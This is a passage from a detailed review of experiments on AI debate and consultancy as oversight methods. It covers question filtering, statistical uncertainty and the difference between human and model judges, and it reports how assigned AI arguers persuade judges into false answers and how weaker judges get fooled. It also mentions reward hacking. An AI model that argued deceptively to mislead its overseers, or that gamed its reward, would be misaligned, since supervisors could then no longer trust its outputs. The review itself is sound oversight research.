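which is slightly better than the −1 for declaring fifty-fifty at the start. If the same judge claimed to be 99% sure, the average would drop to about −1.44, because a confident error costs so much. The charge for extra rounds is small by comparison. For a judge who begins at fifty-fifty, two more rounds are worth their cost if the judge can expect to end at least about 68% sure.

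Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, and the only reward for a good average was a place on a leaderboard. Judges still often stopped too early by the formula's standard. The researchers suggest this was because judging another round took time and effort, which the formula didn't include.

Khan and colleagues also tried a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, but it confused their judges during training. Many concluded that they should always give the most confident answer, which such a rule penalises. The researchers removed the score, asked for honest confidence levels, and had everybody spend an hour or two on an online game that teaches calibration. In the main experiment, judges chose a confidence between 5% and 95% in steps of five, but could not choose 50%.

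Most of these incentives depend on an answer key. Without one, a developer cannot pay a bonus for a right answer, fine a judge for a confident error or calculate S. Only an hourly wage would work unchanged for outputs that nobody can check, but it gives annotators no particular reason to be accurate.

### Learning the right answer afterwards

Judges in three of the four experiments could learn from their mistakes. In the single-turn experiment, where judges saw the right answer immediately after answering, their accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. Parrish and colleagues thought growing familiarity with the format could explain a gain of that size.

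Michael and colleagues gave feedback after every session and held group meetings about the sessions that had gone wrong. They wanted to know how well people judge once both sides have adapted to each other, and feedback was the quickest way to reach that point with limited data. They acknowledge that this feedback may not be available when people use debate to supervise real AI systems.

Annotators who are fooled by a false output usually never find out. Khan and colleagues reproduced that condition best, because they gave feedback only in training. They wanted to know whether people could learn from 24 easy questions that had an answer key, all about magazine articles, and apply the skill to material without one. Their judges were at least as accurate as those of Michael and colleagues, so continuous feedback does not seem necessary for high accuracy.

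Their judges had a lot of practice before the main test, though, having made 2,362 judgments in five weeks of preliminary experiments, an average of more than 100 each. They couldn't check their answers, but they could become familiar with the formats and with GPT-4's style of arguing.

Practice also makes it harder to compare the formats in the study by Michael and colleagues. They started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June. By then the judges were used to debates and were still learning how to question a consultant, so some of debate's ten-point lead could come from familiarity. Months of judging debates could also have made people better at judging anything, which would bias the comparison in favour of consultancy. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by varying which judge saw which question in which format and by randomising the order. They found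 the same ten-point lead, so practice is unlikely to explain most of the lead that Michael and colleagues found.

### Filtering the questions

The questions had to pass several tests, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues describe in *QuALITY* (2021). They hired 22 writers, mostly with a background in literature or teaching, to write questions with four possible answers, and paid a bonus for questions that turned out to be hard. Five people then read each question and its possible answers, and had 40 seconds to search the story it was about and 5 more seconds to choose. Another three or five people read the whole story without a time limit, answered the same questions and rated them.

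Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half of the unhurried readers chose the same answer and most of them found the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. About half of those, 3,360, form QuALITY-HARD, the subset of questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong.

Michael et al. and Khan et al. drew on this subset and added stricter conditions. Both kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. They also removed questions that these readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story, since one well-chosen quote might then end the debate. Khan et al. also required all the unhurried readers to call the question unambiguous, and checked each remaining question by hand. They had 200 usable questions for all their human experiments together, because no judge could see two questions about the same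 story.

The filters make the falsehoods more plausible. QuALITY-HARD includes a question only if a quick search usually fails to find the right answer, and the "best distractor" rule then keeps the strongest of its three wrong answers. Khan and colleagues also used this rule because GPT-4-Turbo tended to concede when nothing in the story supported its answer, and a strong distractor gave it something to quote. An AI model's ordinary mistakes include many weak ones that an annotator would catch, so these judges probably fell for falsehoods more often than annotators would fall for the average mistake.

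The filters also remove ambiguous questions, which raises the judges' measured accuracy. If 11.6% of the questions were as unclear as those that Pang and colleagues rejected, and judges could only guess at them, accuracy would fall from 84% to about 80% in human debate and from 74% to about 71% in human consultancy. Debate's lead would shrink from ten points to nine, so ambiguity affects the accuracy rates more than the gap between them. Annotators can't avoid ambiguous questions, because they have to rate whatever the model has written in reply to whatever somebody asked.

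One effect raises accuracy and the other lowers it, and nobody has measured which is larger. Noisy ratings also make both effects weaker than the rules suggest. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median was 0.71 for the answers but only 0.21 for the best distractor and 0.12 for how much of the story a question required. Another set of three or five readers would often have picked a different distractor.

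Unanimity among so few readers is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If careful readers give the marked answer to a question only 80% of the time, three of them will all give it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). For 59% of the questions that Michael and colleagues used, only three people had read the story without a time limit. Some bad questions got through, and they played a part in 13% of the failed debates, or about three. After each session the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the marked answer was correct, and from these ratings the researchers estimated that an ideal judge would score about 92.5%.

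Parrish and colleagues had used a looser filter, accepting a question if it had a distractor that tempted either hurried or careful readers. When they reread a sample of their debates, they found some questions, such as ones about a story's mood, where both answers could be correct but one was better or more complete. They suspected that such questions make debate about reading comprehension especially difficult. Cleaner questions may be another reason, besides the hidden story, why the later experiments succeeded. But they cannot be the whole reason, because judges in the two-turn experiment answered most questions correctly without any arguments.

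### How much 250 sessions can show

Michael and colleagues compared 154 human debates with 96 human consultancies. If every session were independent of the others, the standard error of the ten-point difference would be

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 154 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 96) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly zero to 20 points. The researchers report a p-value of 0.04 from a proportion test. Such a test normally pools the two groups to estimate the error, which makes it slightly smaller here, about 5.2 points. By either method, the result is on the edge of conventional significance.

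The sessions were not independent, however. The same 19 people judged all of them, and a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses a similar problem in tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage. Related results contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the usual formula gives the wrong standard error. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models, cites the standard correction from survey sampling, which the statistician Leslie Kish devised:

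design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of results in each cluster (for example, all of one judge's sessions), and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

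Suppose the correlation between sessions with the same judge is 0.05. With 250 sessions and 19 judges, each judge has about 13 sessions, so the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.6. The effective sample size drops from 250 to about 156, and the standard error rises from 5.4 to about 6.8 points. The interval becomes −3 to 23 points, which includes zero.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. The calculation is also pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each judge's 13 sessions as if all were in the same format. If the same people judge both formats, a good judge raises accuracy in both, and part of that effect cancels out when we subtract one format's accuracy from the other's.

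Michael and colleagues dealt with this in their robustness checks. They fitted a statistical model in which each judge had a general level of skill and a separate adjustment for each format. Judges were still more accurate in debate than in consultancy, with a p-value of 0.0487. The model's coefficients correspond to about 86% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy for a typical judge. They also checked whether results for the same story or question were more alike than results in general, and found little evidence that they were.

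These checks make the finding more credible, but it remains borderline. The model accounts for differences between judges but not between arguers, although the same few people did most of the arguing. It also estimates the variation between judges from a sample of only 19. *GYROval* warns that a common way of correcting for clusters is unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters, and that with 11 to 20, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Michael and colleagues used a different method, but having few judges is a problem for that method too. *Position* (2025) argues more generally against relying on the usual approximate confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

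The 84% accuracy in human debate also depended heavily on which judges happened to be available. The two best judges decided 36 of the human debates between them, nearly a quarter of the total, and were right every time. Without those two, accuracy would have been about 80%, though it would be unfair to report that as the result, since removing the best performers lowers any average.

### 953 judgments on 47 questions

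Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments in their main test, about half from debates and half from consultancies. If the judgments are all independent, the difference between 88% and 78% has a standard error of about 2.4 points and an interval of about 5 to 15 points.

The judgments cover only 47 questions, with about 20 judgments per question. If judgments of the same question had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 2.0 and the interval would widen to about 3 to 17 points. The correlation would have to reach about 0.18 before the interval included zero. Grouping by judge gives larger clusters, about 45 judgments for each of 21 people, and a correlation of 0.05 within each judge's group would widen the interval to about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

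These figures are again illustrations, and probably too pessimistic for comparing formats. Every question appeared in both formats and every judge worked in both, so a hard question or a weak judge lowered both averages. The overall advantage of debate therefore looks fairly secure in this study. The evidence is weaker for the interactive formats alone, in which the human judge could question the arguers. The reported p-value there was 0.048, and a small upward correction would take it past 0.05.

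This cancelling does not apply to the absolute rate of 88%. Having twenty people judge the same question gives a good estimate of how hard that question is, but little information about the next one. The number of questions (47), rather than the number of judgments (953), therefore limits how well the rate can be predicted for new questions. The preliminary experiments help because they used other questions, and debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both. But they used the same pool of judges and the same kind of story, so we can't tell from them how other people would do with other material.

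The experiments in which arguments didn't help differ greatly in size. The data that Parrish and colleagues released from the single-turn experiment contain 1,472 questions. Three judges answered each question in each version of the task, which gives at least 4,400 judgments per version. The standard error for a difference between versions is therefore about one percentage point, before allowing for clustering. Judges who saw arguments did slightly worse than those who saw only snippets, so the arguments are unlikely to have helped by more than a percentage point or two.

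The two-turn experiment rules out much less, because it had too few judges to reliably detect a modest benefit or harm. It had 16, and the statistics that Parrish and colleagues report imply that only 13 entered the main analysis.

### Pooling the judges

In Khan and colleagues' debates, pooling up to six verdicts on a question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With 47 questions, the difference between 95% and 98% is only one or two questions.

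This is about what we would expect if the judges made their mistakes independently. If three independent judges are each right 88% of the time, the majority will be right 96% of the time. With five judges, it will be right almost 99% of the time.

Voting helps much less if the judges share their mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 88% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 8% of questions and err independently on the rest. A majority of five would then be right about 92% of the time, and adding more judges would not help. If the judges shared all their mistakes, voting would leave accuracy at 88%.

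Because each judge read a different debate, a poor quote in one transcript could not mislead the other judges. Khan and colleagues say they do not know whether pooling mainly evened out the judges' errors or the debaters' errors.

The researchers also pooled repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, with smaller gains. In debate, a majority of three raised accuracy by about four points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. This is as expected from the argument about shared mistakes, since one model is likely to repeat its mistakes across verdicts.

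Voting makes matters worse when most judges are wrong. If each of five independent judges has a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only about 32% of the time. A majority of annotators could fail this way on an output that looks right at first glance but is wrong on careful reading. Similarly, QuALITY-HARD consists of questions that most of the five hurried readers answered incorrectly, so the right answer could not have won a majority of their votes.

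## Model-judged studies that replace the hidden passage with other gaps

A more basic objection to these experiments, which larger samples and unselected judges would not answer, is that the judge hasn't seen the story but can still reason as well as the arguers. Once somebody quotes the line about the invoice in the stolen car, any judge can see why it matters. A judge of a superhuman system's output, however, could read every word of a complete proof or plan and still be unable to tell whether it was sound.

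Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in 2024 in response to Khan and colleagues' paper. He called debates about hidden passages a narrow domain, and wanted readers to see the result as one case found where debate works well, not as a discovery that debate worked on a task chosen because it was interesting. As a more natural test, he suggested having a notably weaker model judge debates about physics questions and comparing its accuracy with what it achieves by solving the problems itself.

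The paper's authors largely agreed. One of them replied that they had tried debates with nothing hidden for a few weeks, without success, and did not consider the failures strong evidence. This author would think less of debate if a new generation of models debated in front of GPT-4, with nothing hidden, on questions where they clearly beat GPT-4, and GPT-4 did no better with the debates than alone. Several later studies come close to this test.

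### Three kinds of gap

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues describe three ways to set up a debate, and what happened when they tried each.

| Gap | Arguers and judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Equally able, but only the arguers see the text | Debate helped |
| Capability | A stronger model argues before a weaker one, and both see everything | With GPT-4 arguing, Claude 2 did no better than alone on MMLU, a set of school and college exam questions |
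| None | The same model argues and judges | On nine of ten benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse with debate than with the best method of answering alone |

The exception in the last row was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The researchers also tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive case. Debate with nothing hidden can therefore fail because the judge can already answer the question or because the debaters can't. A fair test needs questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't, and in 2023 few pairs of models differed enough in ability to allow this while the weaker one was still a competent judge.

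Khan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the information gap. First, a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore them and use its own knowledge, so hiding the story makes the judge rely on them. Second, the researchers could use the strongest available model as the judge, which helped because trivial points easily misled weaker models. Third, a long story nearly always contains something to quote for the wrong answer, whereas on other tasks a model defending the wrong answer often conceded. If it always conceded, the judge would score 100%, but the format would be useless in practice, where nobody could tell the model which answer was wrong.

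These are sensible reasons, but they mean the researchers chose the task partly because debate could succeed on it. Their human judges reached 88% accuracy in a favourable case.

### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of other gaps, without human participants. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave each question two possible answers. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote all the arguments. The judges were three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

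Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge: a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, a version of GPQA in which the arguers could read an expert's explanation of the answer, and QuALITY. The five that hid nothing were MMLU, TruthfulQA, ordinary GPQA, school mathematics problems and logic puzzles. For the mathematics problems, the judge chose between two short computer programs. The logic puzzles had the judge choose between two chains of reasoning, and the researchers had negated some statements in the wrong one. The ninth task combined college-level questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process.

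When the researchers assigned the positions, debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. The evidence is weakest for the image task, since the main text calls the difference significant but an appendix says it was not. Debate did much less well against direct answering:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
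| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate when nothing was hidden, and even that result may be due to chance. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.037 or lower about 14% of the time. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate gave little or no benefit. Leaving out Gemini 1.5 Pro is easy to justify. Gemma 7B is harder to leave out, because it would have done better by ignoring the debate, and it had the largest capability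 gap in the study. A person judging a superhuman system might be in a similar position.

The results also show that debate can beat consultancy and still be worse than giving the judge no arguments. With nothing hidden, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when they answered directly, worse with debate and worst with consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy means only that two opposing arguers lowered accuracy less than one arguer who was wrong half the time. An annotator who can see everything relevant might also do best without reading any arguments.

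On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge was most accurate when it could read the text. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article itself than with a much stronger model's arguments about it. Debate recovered part of the accuracy that judges lost without the article, which is useful only when the judge can't read the source.

### Seeing the flaw and missing it

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, chose the wrong answer even though nothing was hidden from it. In 11 of the 12 debates about the logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the debater with the right answer had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's reasoning.

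Judges in the hidden-passage experiments rarely sided with an error after reading a correct refutation. They mostly chose wrongly because nobody showed them the decisive line, and a more skilful debater could have fixed that. A judge who has read a correct refutation and still sides with the error needs a different kind of help. The objection to hidden passages predicts this failure, and it occurred here even though the judge was as capable as the debaters.

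The other 12 debates were about TruthfulQA. In half of them the question was ambiguous, so the debater with the wrong answer could interpret it to suit that answer. The questions were also partly to blame for some of the stories in the early human experiments.

Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant loss of accuracy, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds. Judges may therefore not be learning from rebuttals, although the main argument for debate is that an opponent can expose a lie. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges can settle many QuALITY questions from the opening statements, but rebuttals didn't help on their other tasks either.

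In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the weaker models argue too, to test whether better debaters lead to better verdicts. Khan and colleagues had found a strong relationship on QuALITY, where the debaters that most often persuaded a model judge also led it to the most accurate verdicts, because skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern where a text was hidden. With nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy varied less too. The hope that debate will improve as AI systems become more capable therefore comes mainly from experiments in which the judge needed the debaters to supply quotes.

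### When both answers are wrong

All these studies share another convenience, which is that exactly one of the two answers is right. The judge can then treat a refutation of one answer as proof of the other. Suppose instead that a judge gives each answer a 40% chance of being right and allows a 20% chance that both are wrong. If a debater now proves that answer B is wrong, the probability of answer A becomes

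0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

In the standard experiment, proof that answer B is wrong would raise the judge's confidence in answer A to 100%. But if both answers are wrong, each debater can truthfully refute the other's answer, and the judge should reject both, which the standard experiment doesn't allow. Annotators often compare two outputs that are both wrong, and a model trained on their preferences learns to produce more of whichever error they preferred.

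In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published experiments that allowed this case. Their arguers proposed their own solutions to coding tasks and to ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged arguments from the larger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged those from Qwen3-8B. The study differs from the earlier ones both in the number of right answers and in letting the arguers choose their own positions.

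Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 combinations of task, model and format, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges benefited from seeing a stronger model's answer but not from the arguments defending it. In nearly every condition, they were at least as accurate when shown only the proposed solutions as they were under debate or consultancy.

The worst results came when the GPT-5 models proposed two solutions to a coding task. Without arguments, the judge endorsed 30% of the wrong solutions. This share rose to 39% when each model defended its own solution separately, and to 90% when the models debated. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 62% of the time after separate defences and 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them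 is right.

Both solutions were right in 82% of these rounds, so the 11% applies to only a small minority of them. But oversight matters most in those rounds, and debate also made the judge less accurate overall. Compared with showing only the solutions, debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the verdicts less accurate. Even if all the other changes were improvements, the net loss in accuracy was about 11 percentage points.

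The judge was a small model that seemed biased towards calling both solutions correct, so people might do better. But annotators might be as reluctant to reject both outputs as some of Parrish and colleagues' judges were to abstain. No experiment covered so far has shown human judges two wrong answers without telling them that one was right.

The one encouraging result was that debate improved on the harder ARC-AGI puzzles, while consultancy did not, when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. With GPT-5-mini proposing one solution and a critic responding, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy, making this the only condition in which debate won.

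Elasky and Nakasako also found that a faulty answer key can distort measured judge accuracy. Of the original 1,140 coding tasks, they found 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. Repairing the set raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, at least twice the margin by which debate beat consultancy in the human experiments.

### Stronger models

Three months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, partly reversed the February result. They used stronger models and a simpler format. In debate, one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

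They measured the judge's success by macro-F1, because a judge that approves everything can have high accuracy if most answers are right. The F1 for a category combines the share of the judge's assignments to that category that are correct with the share of the answers in that category that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong ones. If 80% of answers are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.44, because its F1 for wrong answers is 0.

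| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer's model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
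| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The Gemini pairing is close to the test that one of Khan's co-authors had proposed. Nothing was hidden from the judge, the stronger model solved five times as many puzzles as the judge, and debate helped. But the judge only had to check an answer, and checking a grid puzzle is much easier than solving it.

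Elasky and colleagues found that two things separated the successful pairings from the failures. The critic had to recognise wrong answers better than the judge did when shown only the answer, and the judge had to check what the critic said. They reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, this happened at least 78% of the time in every format. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation rests on only five pairings, and the researchers call it a hypothesis.

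The study suggests that annotators would need critics to give them something easy to check. A critic of computer code can give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that one case without understanding the whole program. The researchers tested only code and puzzles, so we don't know whether critics can find anything as easy to check in a research plan. As in the earlier studies, the whole gain came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals added nothing.

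The new format also avoids the problem that badly affected the February results. The critic argues that an answer is wrong without promoting another, so the judge doesn't have to choose between two wrong answers. The May results therefore don't show that stronger models would do better in debates where both answers are wrong.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call hidden information a poor proxy for a capability gap, and they used expert-level questions with nothing hidden. They returned to the older design in which exactly one side is right, keeping only the 620 questions that one of two strong models answered correctly and the other did not. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing at random between the two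 models' answers would score 50%. Judges who read each model's case separately, with no debate between the models, scored 57.0%.

Judges scored highest, at 62.1%, when the models discussed their disagreement and could change their minds. The models nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often discussion led the models to agree on the correct answer. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%, though a judge would not know which model that was.

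In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) went back to assigning positions, and had Claude Opus 4.5 defend true and false statements about little-known technologies. Of eight model judges that answered from their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% accuracy before the debate to 90% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably had most of the relevant knowledge already, so debate could correct few of their answers and might change some correct ones to wrong ones.

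In all these studies, the researchers prompted the models to argue but did not train them to. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. If they are right, results from prompted debaters may understate what debate could achieve.

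### What a model judge can stand in for

Researchers use model judges because they are cheap and fast, and because they don't remember a story they have already judged. Kenton and colleagues' study made about five million model calls, while Khan and colleagues' main human test produced 953 judgments. Developers also use models to rate other models during training, where the model is the actual judge and not a stand-in for a person. A model judge is useful for predicting human annotators only if it makes the same mistakes they do.

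Khan and colleagues ran both kinds of judge on the same task, with GPT-4-Turbo as the model:

| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No transcript | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Lead of debate over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |

Both the human and model judges did better with debate than with consultancy, so the model's results correctly predicted the direction of the human effect. But debate's lead was more than twice as large with the model as with people, mainly because the model's verdicts in consultancy were little better than chance. If other model judges share this weakness, Kenton and colleagues' results also overstate how much debate would improve on consultancy with human judges.

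The two kinds of judge also erred differently. The people were underconfident in debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every format. Model judges favoured longer arguments regardless of quality, and sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo occasionally did this while more than 98% confident both times. Researchers can reduce these biases by limiting the length of arguments and running each debate in both orders, but these controls can't make models and people find the same things persuasive.

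The experiment with weaker debaters hints at that difference. Model judges had rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5 for persuasiveness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 69% of debates between the two, but human judges were about equally accurate whichever was arguing. The co-author who replied to Greenblatt also said that GPT-4 agreed with the human judges in Michael and colleagues' study much more often on debates than on consultancies. Model judges may therefore be a poorer substitute for people in consultancy, the format that most resembles annotation.

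Lack of practice may explain some of the models' failures. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. Khan and colleagues found some support for this when they trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates, labelled with the right answers. Its accuracy rose to about that of Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning instead made it worse.

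In Carro and colleagues' study, people who judged the debates became more accurate on average, while most of the model judges did not. The negative results with model judges therefore do not show whether debate helps people when nothing is hidden.

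## Human judges who already hold a view on real-world claims

The judges in the science-fiction experiments had no opinion about Pashkov before a session started, so whatever they believed at the end came from the arguments and quotes. People who rate an AI's answers about vaccines, diets or history usually start with an opinion, and some of those opinions are wrong.

A wrong opinion lowers judge accuracy even if the judge weighs the evidence perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

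odds after the arguments = odds before the arguments × strength of the arguments

where strength means how many times likelier the judge would be to hear these arguments if the answer were right than if it were wrong. Suppose the strength is 3. A judge who gives the right answer a 50% chance ends at 75% and chooses it. A judge who gives it a 20% chance starts with odds of 1 to 4 and ends with odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%, and so chooses the wrong answer. Both judges learned the same amount, but only one of them counts as accurate. Real people may also discount evidence against what they believe, which would make the gap wider.

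Two experiments recorded what human judges believed before the arguments began. (Annotators often form their view with the AI's answer already in front of them, which can bias them in other ways.)

### Judges recruited for their beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and chose 68 of them to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

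OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. It could cite web sources that the judge couldn't read. For each claim, the researchers collected factual pages supporting the true version and misinformation supporting the false one. Finding the misinformation often took a targeted search of unreliable sites. GPT-4o then expanded the search results into texts long enough to cite.

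So there was still a hidden text, but a genuine quote from a website can be false, whereas one from a QuALITY story is always a fact about that story. The judge therefore has to decide whether to trust the website as well as whether the arguer is using it fairly.

Judge accuracy before and after the arguments, in percent, was as follows:

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate's lead afterwards |
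|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 | 4.7 |

In the "before" columns, sceptics were surprisingly only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so the beliefs for which the researchers recruited them hardly predicted their answers. Someone who trusts masks in general may still not know how cloth compares with surgical material. The experiment is therefore a better test of how a general attitude affects judging than of what happens when a judge is firmly wrong about the question itself.

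### When the consultant was wrong

Rahman and colleagues also report accuracy separately for consultants who were right and wrong. Combining those figures across all judges gives:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| False | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Consultants moved judges a long way toward both right and wrong answers. Because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average for consultancy understates how persuasive the consultants were. When a consultant defended a falsehood, the judge ended up with the wrong answer in 63% of sessions, compared with 40% for the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study.

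Having an opinion gave judges little protection against being misled. When the consultant disagreed with them, judges switched to the consultant's side in 133 of 223 sessions (60%), although the researchers suggest that people often resist a consultant who disagrees with them. Judges switched more often when the consultant was right (75%) than when the consultant was wrong (51%).

Mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 78% of sessions, and sceptics in 67%. Given how often the consultant was wrong, this difference is enough to explain why consultancy harmed the mainstream group more. Sceptics may have agreed less often because people who distrust official advice about a pandemic also distrust a chatbot, but this is a guess.

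Here too, the result depends on the share correct. If the consultant had been right 70% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way, accuracy in consultancy would have been

0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%

which is level with debate. With a consultant who was right more often than that, a judge would have done better without the second arguer.

Judges' confidence also became less accurate in consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. As in the human consultancies about science fiction, judges would have scored better by always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Part of the penalty may come from the confidence slider, though, since a person who sets it to zero probably means "I have no idea" and not "I am certainly wrong".

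The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, because the debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' accuracy before the arguments was only about two points higher, but careful readers may gain more from an argument. Some of debate's ten-point lead therefore probably comes from differences between the judges rather than the format. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

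The researchers also wanted to check their results on climate claims, but in the June 2025 version of the paper only language models judged those claims. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge could have scored about 80% by answering "true" every time.

### Little-known science with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues, whose model judges mostly gained nothing from debate, presented their human results in October 2026 in an extended version of a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. This study examined the beliefs of the judges rather than those of the arguers, which Carro's group had studied earlier.

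The ten topics included nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. After reading the arguments, they answered the specific question again.

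The researchers included roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. These beliefs mattered much more than those in the COVID-19 study. Before the debate, people with the right general belief answered 62% of the specific questions correctly, compared with 20% for people with the wrong one.

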